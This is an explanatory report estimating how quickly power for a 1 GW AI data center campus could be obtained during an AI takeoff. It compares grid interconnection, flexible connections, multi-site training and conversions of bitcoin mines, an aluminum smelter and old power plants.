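# How fast electric power for AI data centers could be built during a takeoff

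## What it takes to power an AI data center, and how fast demand is growing

An AI data center is one or more buildings full of chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. The largest now draw as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI chips and data centers, estimated in late November 2026 that the biggest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, had 1,246 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW), about the output of one large nuclear reactor. Power plants, grid connections and heavy electrical equipment usually take longer to build than data centers, so a company can own the chips and the building and still have to wait for power.

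The wait for power matters most in a takeoff, a period in which AI improves very fast because it does much of the work of improving itself. AI systems that do research need computing power both to reason and to run experiments, so the number of chips running limits how much research they can do. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a takeoff could begin without new power plants. But a lab that wants ten times the chips needs nearly ten times the electricity. Analysts disagree over whether power will hold AI back by months or by years.

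Suppose a company decides in December 2026 to build a campus that draws 1 GW, enough for around a million US homes. We can compare every way of powering this campus by its time to power, meaning the time from the decision to build until electricity is available at the site. The time to the first 100 MW matters as well as the time to the full gigawatt, because companies switch on large campuses one building at a time.

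### From the power plant to the chip

A generator at a power plant usually produces alternating current at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. A transformer, a device that changes the voltage of alternating current, raises this to several hundred thousand volts for transmission. Power equals voltage times current, and the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, so sending the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current and loses a hundredth as much heat. High-voltage lines carry the power to a substation at the campus. There, large transformers lower the voltage to tens of thousands of volts, and switchgear (breakers, switches and fuses) routes the power and cuts it off when something fails.

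Cables then run to each building, where smaller transformers lower the voltage again to a few hundred volts. If the main supply fails, batteries power the computers for the seconds or minutes that backup generators, mostly diesel, take to start. In the racks, power supplies convert alternating current to direct current, and small converters beside each chip lower the voltage to about one volt. Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat, and the pumps, chillers and fans that move the heat outdoors also use power.

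A campus with its own power plant doesn't need the long-distance lines at first, but it still needs most of the equipment from the substation inward. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, such sites almost always connect to the grid at some point. The equipment comes from different makers with different waiting times. The campus opens when the last part arrives, so turbines that come in one year are of little use if the transformers take three.

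### Which gigawatt?

Power is the rate of energy use, so drawing 1 GW for a full year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) of energy. Joule Post's *How Much Energy Does an AI Data Center Use?* (2026) reports that the consultancy Gartner expects AI servers to use 175 TWh in 2026, up from 95 TWh in 2025. Using 175 TWh in a year requires an average draw of 20 GW. The equipment that powers the servers needs more capacity than that because builders size it for peak demand. Epoch AI estimates that large AI data centers draw, on average, 60–80% of their capacity.

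A second confusion is that company announcements of "gigawatt" campuses may mean either facility power, which is all the power a data center draws, or IT power, which covers only the computing equipment. The announcements also often describe a final size that is years away. The chips take less than half of facility power. At many sites, Epoch AI estimates IT power by multiplying the chips' rated power by 1.74 to allow for other processors, networking and the rest of the computing equipment. It then multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, or by 1.4 for others, to allow for cooling and electrical losses, which gives facility power. The example campus has 1 GW of facility power, of which about 770 MW is IT power, including about 440 MW for the chips.

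The supply also has to be firm, meaning the campus can count on it at any hour. A solar farm with a maximum output of 1 GW and a capacity factor of 25% (its average output divided by its maximum) produces 250 MW on average and nothing at night. The grid is firm because it pools hundreds of plants that rarely fail at the same time. A campus that leaves the grid has to buy spare generators or batteries to be as reliable.

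### Waiting time and yearly output

News about power equipment tends to dwell on lead times, the time between ordering a piece of equipment and receiving it. A long lead time is compatible with fast growth. A rough formula connects the two:

waiting time ≈ backlog ÷ yearly output

A backlog is the equipment that customers have ordered but not yet received. Suppose the makers of some machine have a backlog of 80 GW and ship 20 GW a year. A new customer waits about four years, even though 20 GW of machines reach customers every year. If the makers expand and ship 30 GW in the second year and 45 GW in the third, they clear the backlog in two years and eight months.

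The company behind the example campus therefore cares about its place in the queue, and it may pay another customer for an earlier one. This would bring the company's delivery date forward without adding to total supply. A forecast of the total power available to AI should use yearly output and how fast it can rise. The formula is approximate because it assumes steady output and real orders, and buyers in a shortage sometimes order from several makers and cancel later.

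### How much power AI needs

No one meters the power used by the world's AI chips, so estimates start from chip sales. Epoch AI took the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold, multiplied each type by its rated power, and multiplied the total by 2.5 to estimate the power of the whole facilities. This gave about 30 GW at the end of 2025, close to the peak demand of New York State.

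Two trends carry this figure forward. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Chips also do more work per watt each year: Epoch AI put the improvement at 40% a year for leading AI chips. Power demand grows by the first factor divided by the second:

3.3 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 2.4

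If facility power grows 2.4-fold a year, it would rise from 30 GW to roughly 70 GW at the end of 2026 and 170 GW at the end of 2027. The world would have to add 40 GW in 2026 and another 100 GW in 2027.

The largest single sites have grown at nearly the same pace. Epoch AI found that the record for IT power at one data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.7). The agreement is encouraging, but the trend rests on only six records, two of which were set when Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, broke its own record. The record sites expected in 2028 would have about half the power the trend implies. This may reflect a real slowdown, or it may be an artifact of Epoch counting a planned site only once construction has begun, since a fast builder could still start in 2027 and finish in 2028.

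The power use of individual AI companies has grown faster than the industry's. OpenAI's computing used 0.2 GW in 2023, 0.6 GW in 2024 and 1.9 GW in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Some outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026, and OpenAI's own internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts, as Epoch AI reported. These companies are taking a growing share of the world's chips, so their growth overstates the industry's.

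The newest totals suggest that 70 GW is too high for December 2026. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks have 20.4 GW of facility power and an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. If the remaining chips use the same power per unit of computing capacity, the world total is about 44 GW. The 90% interval for that share is 30% to 79%, which gives a range of 26 to 68 GW. The remaining chips are probably older and less efficient on average, which would raise the total somewhat. Yicai's *机构：预估2026年全球数据中心电力需求容量将达161GW，年增约31%* (2026) reports a similar figure that the market researcher TrendForce reached by a different method. TrendForce estimates 161 GW for all data centers in 2026, with AI servers making up 33.4%, or about 54 GW. Gartner's average of 20 GW implies 25–33 GW of capacity at 60–80% use, or perhaps 33–43 GW if the figure leaves out cooling. Capacity was rising during the year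 that Gartner averaged, so the year-end figure would be higher.

Part of the gap comes from what each method counts. Sales figures include every chip that its maker has delivered, and Epoch AI assumes that chips take about a quarter of a year to go into service. At 2.4-fold annual growth, a lag of one quarter lowers 70 GW to about 56 GW. The rest could come from several rough spots in the sum:

- Rated power is a maximum, and real chips often draw less.
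- The multiplier of 2.5 comes from one Nvidia server design. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the ratio of facility power to chip power as roughly two.
- The sum ignores chips that owners have retired, as well as those from smaller makers.
- Efficiency has improved by only 26% a year across a broader set of chips, which would make power demand grow faster than 2.4-fold.

Growth in sales has also slowed since the rush of 2023. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Because chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year, the power needed for new chips grows about 1.8-fold a year. The longer trend implies that about 17 GW of the 30 GW was added during 2025. If additions grow 1.8-fold a year from there, they will reach 31 GW in 2026 and 55 GW in 2027, bringing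 the total to about 60 GW and then 115 GW.

A fair estimate of the AI capacity running in December 2026 is therefore 45 to 60 GW, and 70 GW is a high estimate of what all delivered chips would need at full load. Forecasts have also risen quickly. In August 2025, *Scaling Intelligence* (EPRI, 2025), a white paper by the electric power industry's research institute and Epoch AI, projected that US AI data centers could need more than 50 GW in 2030. By July 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) projected that they would need 100 GW that year if the trend continues.

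A takeoff could break these trends. If computing capacity grew tenfold during 2027 while efficiency improved at its usual pace, power demand would grow about sevenfold, from 70 GW to 500 GW. If AI also designed better chips and doubled their efficiency within the year, demand would still reach 350 GW.

| Case | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Added in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year | 70 GW | 170 GW | 100 GW |
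| Computing power of chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year | 60 GW | 115 GW | 55 GW |
| Computing capacity grows tenfold in 2027 | 70 GW | 500 GW | 430 GW |

All US consumers drew an average of about 470 GW of electricity in 2024, based on figures in Joule Post. The tenfold case would mean adding nearly that much in one year, and chip factories would have to sell about thirteen times as much computing power as in 2026, so chips might well run short before electricity did. The case is mainly useful as a high-end benchmark to compare with the power supply.

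### Why companies pay extra for speed

Electricity is a small part of what an AI data center costs. Ostrovsky argues that operators who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power too. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networks and $12 billion to buildings, land and utility works. At that rate, the example campus, with 770 MW of IT power, needs about $20 billion of servers and networks, or $5 billion a year over an assumed working life of four years.

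If the campus draws 70% of its capacity on average, it uses about 6.1 TWh of electricity a year. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what US factories pay, that costs about $490 million. The chips and their servers therefore cost about ten times as much as the power that runs them. The ratio depends on the electricity price and how long the hardware lasts, but power is the smaller cost under any plausible assumptions about either.

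Delay therefore costs an AI company far more than expensive electricity does. Hardware worth $5 billion a year loses nearly $100 million for each week it sits idle. Paying double for a year's electricity adds about as much cost as five weeks of delay. An AI company can therefore save money by buying a generator that would be far too expensive for an ordinary utility, if it starts running a few months sooner. A company that expects a delay can avoid the cost of idle hardware by ordering its chips later, and it will get better ones. But it still loses time, which may be worth more than the money saved if it is racing other labs.

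### How fast gigawatt sites go up

Power supply has to keep up with a fast construction schedule. At the 13 large US sites covered by Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, including projections for sites still under construction. Epoch AI dates the milestones by looking for land clearing and finished roofs in satellite images. It allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, to fit out the interior and install racks and networks, and longer if cooling or power equipment is not yet in place.

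The one-year figure was a projection by xAI, now part of SpaceX, for Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI, the site took about 16 months to pass 1 GW of facility power, going from no capacity at the end of February 2025 to 239 MW of IT power by October 2025 and 946 MW by June 2026. New Carlisle went from 398 to 910 MW of IT power in the nine months to March 2026. Smaller projects have moved faster. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana is at the slow end. It appears in Epoch's records from December 2024 and should open its first phase in January 2028. Individual dates can be off by six months, and the fastest sites are, almost by definition, those whose owners had found a way to get power.

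If the company building the example campus already has land and permits, and builds at the pace of Colossus 2, its first halls will be ready for power around August 2027 and the full gigawatt around April 2028. On a two-year schedule, which is still fast for heavy construction, the full gigawatt will be ready in December 2028.

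## Connecting to the grid

Most data centers buy their power through the local utility, the company that owns the wires and serves the customers in an area. In much of the United States, a separate grid operator runs the high-voltage network for a region and decides from minute to minute which plants generate. PJM runs the largest of these grids, which reaches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina. ERCOT runs the grid for most of Texas. Interconnection means the studies, agreements and construction that connect a consumer or a power plant to the grid.

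### From request to power

The company behind the example campus would first ask the utility to connect a particular site. It would state how much power it needs in each year, pay a deposit and usually show that it controls the land.

Engineers then add the campus to a computer model of the grid at peak demand. They look for lines and transformers that would overload, either in normal operation or after any one piece of equipment fails, and check that the voltage stays within limits. If something would overload, the utility works out how to fix it, such as with heavier wire on an existing line, a larger substation or a new line, and estimates the cost. The company can accept the cost, ask for less power or withdraw. If it accepts, it signs an agreement on costs and dates, often with a minimum payment that it owes even if it uses less power than planned. The utility then orders the equipment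 and builds the upgrades.

Utilities rarely publish how long each step takes for consumers, but power plants go through similar steps, and their records give a rough guide. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) puts the median time from request to agreement at 34 months for agreements signed in 2023. The median time from request to connection was 55 months that year, up from less than 20 months in 2005. The two figures cover different plants, but the gap between them suggests that construction takes about 21 months. *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a median of five years for plants that opened in 2025. For large consumers in PJM, the study alone takes about two years (PJM, 2026).

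Construction time depends on what the site lacks. A new substation beside a strong existing line takes perhaps two to three years, much of it spent waiting for transformers. A long new line takes far longer. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives more than ten years for the average overhead transmission line, and permits and local opposition account for much of that. A company in a hurry should therefore look for a site that needs little more than a substation.

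### How a power plant's connection differs

A power plant applies to the grid operator under federal rules and waits in a public queue, while a large consumer applies to its utility, mostly under state rules and the utility's own procedures. PJM has no queue for consumers. It relies on utilities to report the large customers they expect, then adds their demand to its forecast (PJM, 2026).

Engineers check whether the lines can carry a new plant's power away, whereas for a new consumer they check whether the lines can bring enough power in. The utility also needs to know that someone will generate that power. Rob Gramlich, president of the consulting firm Grid Strategies, told Osmonbekov that utilities don't generally connect customers they cannot reliably serve. The slow queue for power plants can therefore delay a data center even when the lines to it are ready. In 2025 PJM could not buy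 enough future generating capacity to meet projected demand, and ERCOT forecasts a shortfall in summer 2028, according to Works in Progress.

Texas connects power plants faster than other regions because ERCOT uses a method called connect and manage. A plant can start before the utility finishes the grid upgrades, as long as it reduces its output when the lines are full. This method does not give data centers the right to start early.

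### Queues full of doubtful projects

Northern Virginia is the world's largest data center market, and the utility Dominion Energy serves most of it. *Large Load Forecasting for Outage Scheduling* (Ghosh, 2026) reports that by June 2026, about 25 GW of large consumers had projected connection dates through 2031, and Dominion was studying another 45 GW without dates. Together, these requests are nearly three times the highest demand ever recorded in Dominion's zone. About ten more arrive each month, adding 2–3 GW.

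Actual use is much smaller. Blackwell (2026), who directs Dominion's data center practice, put the combined 2025 peak of the data centers it serves at 4 GW. Connecting the 25 GW by 2031 would add about six times that, although data centers usually draw less than they reserve. The example campus would wait behind all of those projects. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* reported waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia in 2025, and more requests have arrived since.

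Many of these projects will never be built. Some developers apply before they have a customer, and some apply to several utilities for the same project and keep whichever connection comes first. In May 2026, Dominion had over 50 GW of data centers at some stage of contracting, but only about 10.4 GW under electric service agreements, the contracts to supply power (MarketBeat, 2026). AEP Ohio, another PJM utility, tightened its requirements in 2025, and its queue fell from 30 GW to 13 GW, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. If Dominion's 70 GW shrank in the same proportion, about 30 GW would remain, more than seven times what its data centers drew in 2025.

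In October 2025, data centers seeking to connect to ERCOT's grid totaled 143.5 GW, while the record demand from all ERCOT customers was 85.9 GW. PJM (2026) counts about 10 GW of large data centers in service in its region and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. This forecast is probably a better guide to how much will be connected than the volume of requests, because PJM now asks utilities which customers have signed contracts and which have applied elsewhere.

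Doubtful projects delay real ones. Engineers study each applicant on the assumption that earlier applicants will pay for and build their upgrades. When an earlier applicant withdraws, engineers may have to repeat the later studies. Works in Progress reports that developers withdrew 72% of the requests made since 2000. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a 242 MW wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the wind farm had started running.

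### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states, while state commissions regulate sales to consumers. In October 2025, the Secretary of Energy asked FERC to standardize how large consumers connect. On June 18, 2026, FERC responded by ordering six grid operators to defend their rules or propose better ones. In its order on the grid operator PJM, *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026), FERC suggested defining a large load as a new customer with peak demand of at least 50 MW at a single site, connected above 69,000 volts. It asked for clear study procedures, more transparent costs and new services for flexible consumers. It also told PJM to avoid disrupting existing agreements, so companies with signed contracts keep most of their head start.

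FERC issued separate orders to grid operators instead of writing one national rule. *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), by the law firm Willkie, argues that separate orders have worked well in the past and limit the risk of lawsuits. White & Case, another law firm, sees legal risks in this approach, including that evidence from a general rulemaking may not justify an order against a particular operator.

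PJM filed its answer on November 16, 2026. Under its plan, Fast Energization, PJM would study power plants and large consumers together and cut the study from two years to one. PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027. A two-year study that starts now would end around December 2028. If FERC approves the plan and the example campus enters a one-year study in mid-2027, the study would end in mid-2028, about six months sooner. *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions* (Miller 2026), written on behalf of corporate electricity buyers, argues that the combined queue would slow down both plants and customers. That could happen if large projects withdraw, because one withdrawal could change the study results for both groups. PJM hopes to prevent this with stricter financial requirements earlier in the process.

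Letting data centers draw power before the upgrades are finished could save more time. In December 2025 FERC ordered PJM to offer an interim service, lasting until the upgrades are complete, to data centers that share a connection with a power plant. The service is non-firm, meaning the operator can interrupt it when the grid is short of power. On June 5, 2026 FERC approved a similar service at the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in the central plains. A large consumer there can take whatever power is available for up to seven years while it waits for firm service, and it doesn't have to share a connection with a power plant. FERC's orders of June 18 push the other operators toward similar services. In their November filings, some of them focused on flexible consumers and on rules for customers that bring their own generating capacity (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely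 watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

PJM also tried to require large consumers without matching new generation to accept power interruptions. FERC rejected most of that plan in October 2026 because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). The decision spares new data centers this requirement, but it also removes one way for PJM to connect them before it has enough power plants.

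Regulators are also trying to connect new power plants to the grid faster. Troutman Energy Report's *PJM Proposes Expedited Generator Interconnection Track* (2026) describes a fast track in PJM for up to ten large projects a year, which FERC approved in June. SPP has a fast process for plants that serve only one large consumer and are within two substations of it. A large gas plant takes about four years to plan, finance and build, so a project that enters either process now would supply power from about 2030.

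State decisions have mostly concerned who pays and who may join the connection queue. Virginia's regulator created a new rate class for large consumers, starting in 2027, and required Dominion to run a formal queue, according to the Compute Law Blog. In August 2026 it ordered Dominion to charge some transmission costs directly to data centers (DiGangi, 2026, *Dominion ordered to directly assign some transmission costs to data centers*). In Texas, a 2025 law, Senate Bill 6, requires consumers of 75 MW or more to pay at least $100,000 for their first connection study and to disclose duplicate requests in the state. It also lets ERCOT order newer large consumers disconnected in an emergency.

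These state measures can shorten the wait for a serious project by driving others out, although they don't add power lines. They work only if the price of a place in the queue is high enough. SPP's fee and deposits for its main large-consumer study total at most $310,000. The servers and networks for the example campus cost about $20 billion, so a well-funded developer could easily afford to reserve a dozen places.

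### Flexible load

Engineers size a grid for the few hours of the year when demand is highest, usually on very hot afternoons or very cold mornings. Much of the equipment is idle the rest of the time. In 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time, according to Works in Progress. A flexible load, a consumer that agrees to draw less power when the grid is short of it, can use this idle capacity and needs fewer new plants and lines.

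Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 how much new load the grid could take if that load were flexible. They took several years of hourly demand in 22 regions that cover nearly the whole country and added a constant new load to each. They assumed that the new load would cut back whenever necessary to keep total demand below the region's past seasonal peak. They then looked for the largest load that would lose only a small share of its yearly energy to these cuts.

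| Energy the new load gives up each year | Room for new load in the US | Same energy as a full shutdown of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 22 hours |
| 0.5% | about 100 GW | 44 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 88 hours |

The cuts would usually be partial. At 0.5%, the new load would drop by 25% on average for about two hours at a time, in fewer than 200 hours a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *America May Not Need a Massive Energy Build-Out*. But under this method, the new load would have to stop drawing power from the grid entirely when existing customers alone reach the old peak.

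This is a very good trade for an AI company. Leaving the example campus's hardware idle 0.5% of the time wastes about $25 million, less than a two-day delay would.

The spare grid capacity is harder to use than the totals suggest, because the Duke method treats each region as a single pool and can miss a full line or an overloaded transformer near the site. A local line may also run short of capacity at different hours than the region does. A gigawatt campus needs at least its own substation, so the Council on Foreign Relations article overstates the case when it describes the 100 GW as needing no new delivery infrastructure. Varun Sivaram, who wrote the article, founded Emerald AI, which sells software for making data centers' power use flexible.

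The estimate also leaves out plant breakdowns and the reserves that operators hold against them. Flexibility can fill the existing gap between average and peak demand only once, and other customers will take up some of that gap too. Osmonbekov cites a projection from the North American grid's reliability watchdog that summer peak demand will rise by more than 224 GW in ten years, partly because of data centers.

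CSIS finds effectively no spare capacity nationally and argues that every new gigawatt of data centers needs a matching gigawatt of dependable generation in the same region. This is compatible with the Duke estimate, because CSIS counts plants that can run at the peak, when an ordinary data center would still draw full power, while the Duke estimate covers all the other hours.

### Can data centers really cut back?

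A data center can draw less power from the grid by slowing its chips, pausing work that can wait, or moving that work to another site. It can also switch to batteries or its own generators and keep computing. Slowing or pausing is harder in a large training run because thousands of chips work in step, so they must all slow down together or save their progress and stop.

Emerald AI tried the software approach in Phoenix in 2025. It cut the power of a working cluster of 256 Nvidia chips by 25% for three hours during peak demand, while the most important jobs kept running at acceptable speed. The result is encouraging, but a cluster that size draws well under a megawatt, and the chips in the example campus draw more than a thousand times as much.

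A much larger event happened by accident on July 22, 2026, when a routine disturbance on PJM's grid caused data centers drawing nearly 3.9 GW to switch to their own generators, as PJM reported. This was well over a third of the large data center load PJM serves. Backup generators can evidently carry gigawatts for a while, but the sudden loss of so much demand disturbed voltage and frequency, with effects across the whole eastern grid. PJM has since proposed rules, to take effect on January 16, 2027, that would make data centers stay connected through brief disturbances. New ones would have to show they can do so before connecting.

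A useful cut in demand therefore needs advance warning and a controlled pace. SPP normally limits large consumers to changes of 20 MW per minute, so the example campus would need about 13 minutes to cut its demand by a quarter and 50 minutes to stop drawing grid power. Batteries that last a few hours would cover most of the cuts in the Duke study. But a winter storm can strain the grid for days, and the campus would then have to run generators or stop work. Air permits often limit how many hours diesel generators may run.

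*What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives* (Savalia, 2026) predicts that customers who are ready to be flexible about when they draw power from the grid will get connected faster. This seems right where the region is short of power only when demand peaks. Where a local line is full for thousands of hours a year, a non-firm connection might leave expensive chips idle too often to be worthwhile. The company should ask for the expected number of interrupted hours and, if it can, a contractual limit on them.

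### Several smaller connections

The company could also build ten sites of 100 MW, or four of 250 MW, and link them with optical fiber. A grid that would need a new line for 1 GW may have room for 100 MW after modest work. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a wait of more than seven years for data centers above 100 MW in Northern Virginia. The sites would have to be separate, because FERC's suggested definition of a large load adds up all the connections at a single site. Dividing one campus among several substations would not make it a smaller load under that definition.

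Sites can answer users' questions almost independently, but to train a model together they have to keep their copies of it the same. In the usual method, each site works on different data, calculates how the model's parameters should change, and exchanges the results with the others before the next step. For a model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each, one exchange involves about 16 trillion bits, which a link carrying 10 trillion bits per second would move in 1.6 seconds. If a training step takes 20 seconds, the delay is about 8%, and the sites can avoid some of it by sending results while they are still computing. They can also exchange results less often, although the model may then learn less from each step.

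Google trained its largest first-generation Gemini model across several data centers in 2023, so splitting training across sites works for frontier models. Most of the drawbacks come from having to build and connect more sites. Ten sites need ten parcels of land, ten sets of permits and ten substations, and utilities have to study ten connection requests. A delay at one site holds back part of the capacity. But the grids in different regions are rarely most strained at the same time, so the company can cut back at one site and keep the others running.

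Splitting the campus across ten sites would probably speed up the first 100 MW more than the last. The company could start at whichever site connects first, but it would still need to find nine others, and many developers are looking for the same spare capacity.

### When the example campus would get power

If the company applies at the start of 2027 for an ordinary connection near a strong line outside Northern Virginia, the study would end around the end of 2028 at PJM's present pace. The company would sign an agreement in early 2029, and the utility would spend two to three years on the substation and upgrades. Part of the substation may open early, so the first 100 MW could arrive in 2030 and the full gigawatt in late 2031. The five-year total matches the recent median for power plants.

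With a flexible connection, the company might finish a shorter study by the end of 2027 and start non-firm service as soon as the substation is ready. If it pays for long-lead equipment during the study, it could have its first 100 MW in late 2028 and the full gigawatt in early 2030. Firm service would follow when the utility finished the wider upgrades.

| Connection | First 100 MW | Full gigawatt |
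|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Northern Virginia | 2032–2034 | 2034 or later |
| Ordinary, good site elsewhere | 2030 (range 2029–2031) | Late 2031 (range 2030–2033) |
| Flexible, good site elsewhere | Late 2028 (range early 2028 to 2029) | Early 2030 (range 2029–2031) |

These dates are rough estimates, and those for flexible connections assume that the local operator offers non-firm service by the time the substation is ready. A site that needs a long new line would miss all of them. If built at the pace of Colossus 2, the first halls would be ready for power in August 2027, more than a year before even the flexible connection is likely to deliver power.

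## Taking over sites that already have power

A company can skip much of the wait for a new connection by buying a site that already has one. Bitcoin mines, aluminum smelters and power plants all have connections of hundreds of megawatts, and an AI company can often pay more for these sites than their current owners can earn from them.

### What the buyer pays for

In May 2026 Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that now also builds data centers, paid $232.5 million for a company with 260 acres in Hunt County, Texas, and an agreement for 430 MW of power, according to TheEnergyMag's *Core Scientific Reveals $232M Texas Acquisition* (2026). Even at $50,000 an acre, the land would be worth only $13 million. The rest of the price, about half a million dollars per megawatt, was for the power agreement. AI hardware drawing 430 MW loses about $40 million a week while idle, so the agreement pays for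 itself if it brings power six weeks sooner.

The buyer of a developed site usually gets the land, the lines, the substation and its large transformers along with the right to draw power, but replaces nearly everything past the substation. Bitcoin machines work independently and can stop at any moment at little cost, so miners typically keep them in simple sheds with fans, a modest internet connection and no backup power. AI chips need liquid cooling, backup generators and fast optical links. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips also weighs about 1.4 tonnes, more than many old floors can bear, so developers often build new halls beside the old ones.

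### Bitcoin mines

The investment firm Galaxy bought Helios, a 180 MW bitcoin mine in West Texas, for $65 million in December 2022, according to The Block's *Galaxy delivers 133 MW of critical IT load to CoreWeave*. Galaxy later leased the site to CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, and promised the first phase for the first half of 2026. Galaxy reports that it delivered this phase on schedule, with 200 MW of power, including 133 MW for computing equipment. Satellite images described in Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* (2026) show land clearing at the end of May 2025 and a finished building, with its cooling equipment and generators, in mid-June 2026. Epoch AI allowed time for CoreWeave to install its chips by the end of August, about 15 months after the land clearing.

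Galaxy borrowed $1.4 billion for the first phase, or 80% of its cost, according to CommercialSearch's *Galaxy Lands $1.4B for Texas Data Center Campus*. That puts the full cost at about $1.75 billion, or $13 million per megawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's usual figure for a data center without its servers and networks is $12 million per megawatt, so buying a mine saves little or no money, though it does save time.

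Core Scientific's conversion in Denton, Texas, also for CoreWeave, began in November 2024. TheEnergyMag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas* (2025) reported that rain and wind in the summer of 2025 delayed the contractors by about 60 days, and that completion slipped by several months. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* (2026) puts the site at 8 MW in May 2025, 67 MW in December, 131 MW by early March 2026 and 262 MW in July. Core Scientific planned to spend about $6.1 billion on the conversion, according to TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026). This is about twice what 260 MW of data center normally costs without servers, so it may include some of the computing equipment.

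Both sites had a grid connection from the start, but they still took more than a year to get 100 MW of AI chips running because construction had become the bottleneck.

The miner gives up bitcoin income in return for rent. Core Scientific earned $30.1 million from its own mining in the first quarter of 2026, down from $67.2 million a year earlier, although changes in the bitcoin price also affect this figure. Its revenue from hosting other companies' computers rose from $8.6 million to $77.5 million over the same period (Core Scientific, 2026). Converting a site may also make the grid less flexible. Many Texas miners switch off when demand peaks and power is expensive, while an AI company would rather keep its chips running. A conversion can therefore raise peak demand even if the connection stays the same size.

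### An aluminum smelter

Smelters make aluminum by running a large electric current through molten material day and night, so one smelter can draw as much power as a large data center. Century Aluminum shut its smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky, in 2022, and more than 600 people lost their jobs. TeraWulf, another bitcoin miner that now builds data centers, bought the site in February 2026. In July, Anthropic signed a 20-year lease with TeraWulf worth about $19 billion (Chen, 2026, *TeraWulf signs 20-year Anthropic AI infrastructure lease worth US$19B*).

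The site keeps its five 161,000-volt circuits, which can deliver 482 MW. Crews are demolishing the smelter to make room for about 370 MW of computing equipment. In a plan submitted to the state in August, TeraWulf (2026) estimated that buildings and site works would cost $3.5–4.0 billion and that Anthropic would spend about $10 billion more on servers and other equipment. Traderzeitung's *TeraWulf* (2026) reports that TeraWulf signed a power agreement in March and that regulators approved it in August. The site went from purchase to an approved power supply in about seven months, while large consumers in PJM wait about two years for a study.

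It is too early to say whether Hawesville will open on time. If construction takes as long after approval as it did in Denton, the whole site will be running around spring 2028. TeraWulf is also developing a 1 GW site in eastern Kentucky and expects the first 500 MW there to start arriving in the second half of 2028, according to tED Magazine's *TeraWulf Acquires Muskie Data Campus*.

The site came with the smelter's power lines but not its electricity supply. The local utility, Big Rivers, will buy the power on the regional market and pass the cost on to TeraWulf. The company's tax estimates imply a power bill of about $230 million a year. Power plants in the region will have to meet 482 MW of demand that they haven't had to meet since 2022. In an emergency, Big Rivers can cut off the data center before its other customers.

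Those customers should benefit, because TeraWulf will pay more than $26 million a year in transmission charges and surcharges. The gain in jobs is smaller, since TeraWulf expects to employ about 95 people permanently and Anthropic perhaps as many again. The smelter's jobs were already gone, but demolition ends any chance of reopening it. Buying out a working smelter would eliminate existing jobs in the area and some of the country's aluminum production.

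### Old power plants and shared connections

A retired coal or gas plant often has some of the strongest transmission lines in its region. But its connection rights only covered sending power to the grid, so a data center there still needs a new study. In PJM, the owner of a closed plant also normally loses those rights after a year unless it has applied to reuse them.

TeraWulf's Lake Mariner campus in Barker, New York, stands on the site of a coal plant that closed in 2020. The company mined bitcoin there before building AI data centers, which cost roughly $9.5–10 million per megawatt of computing capacity. In February 2026 it agreed to buy the Morgantown Generating Station in Maryland, a former coal plant where other units still provide 210 MW. It plans a first phase of about 500 MW and an eventual total of up to 1 GW, with new generation and batteries on site, according to Blockspace's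 *TeraWulf surges 10% after 1.5 GW Hawesville, Morgantown acquisitions*. The purchase still needed regulatory approval at the time, so it is too early to judge whether the project will keep to its schedule. New generation also takes time to build, and developers who want gas turbines have to wait for manufacturers to fill earlier orders.

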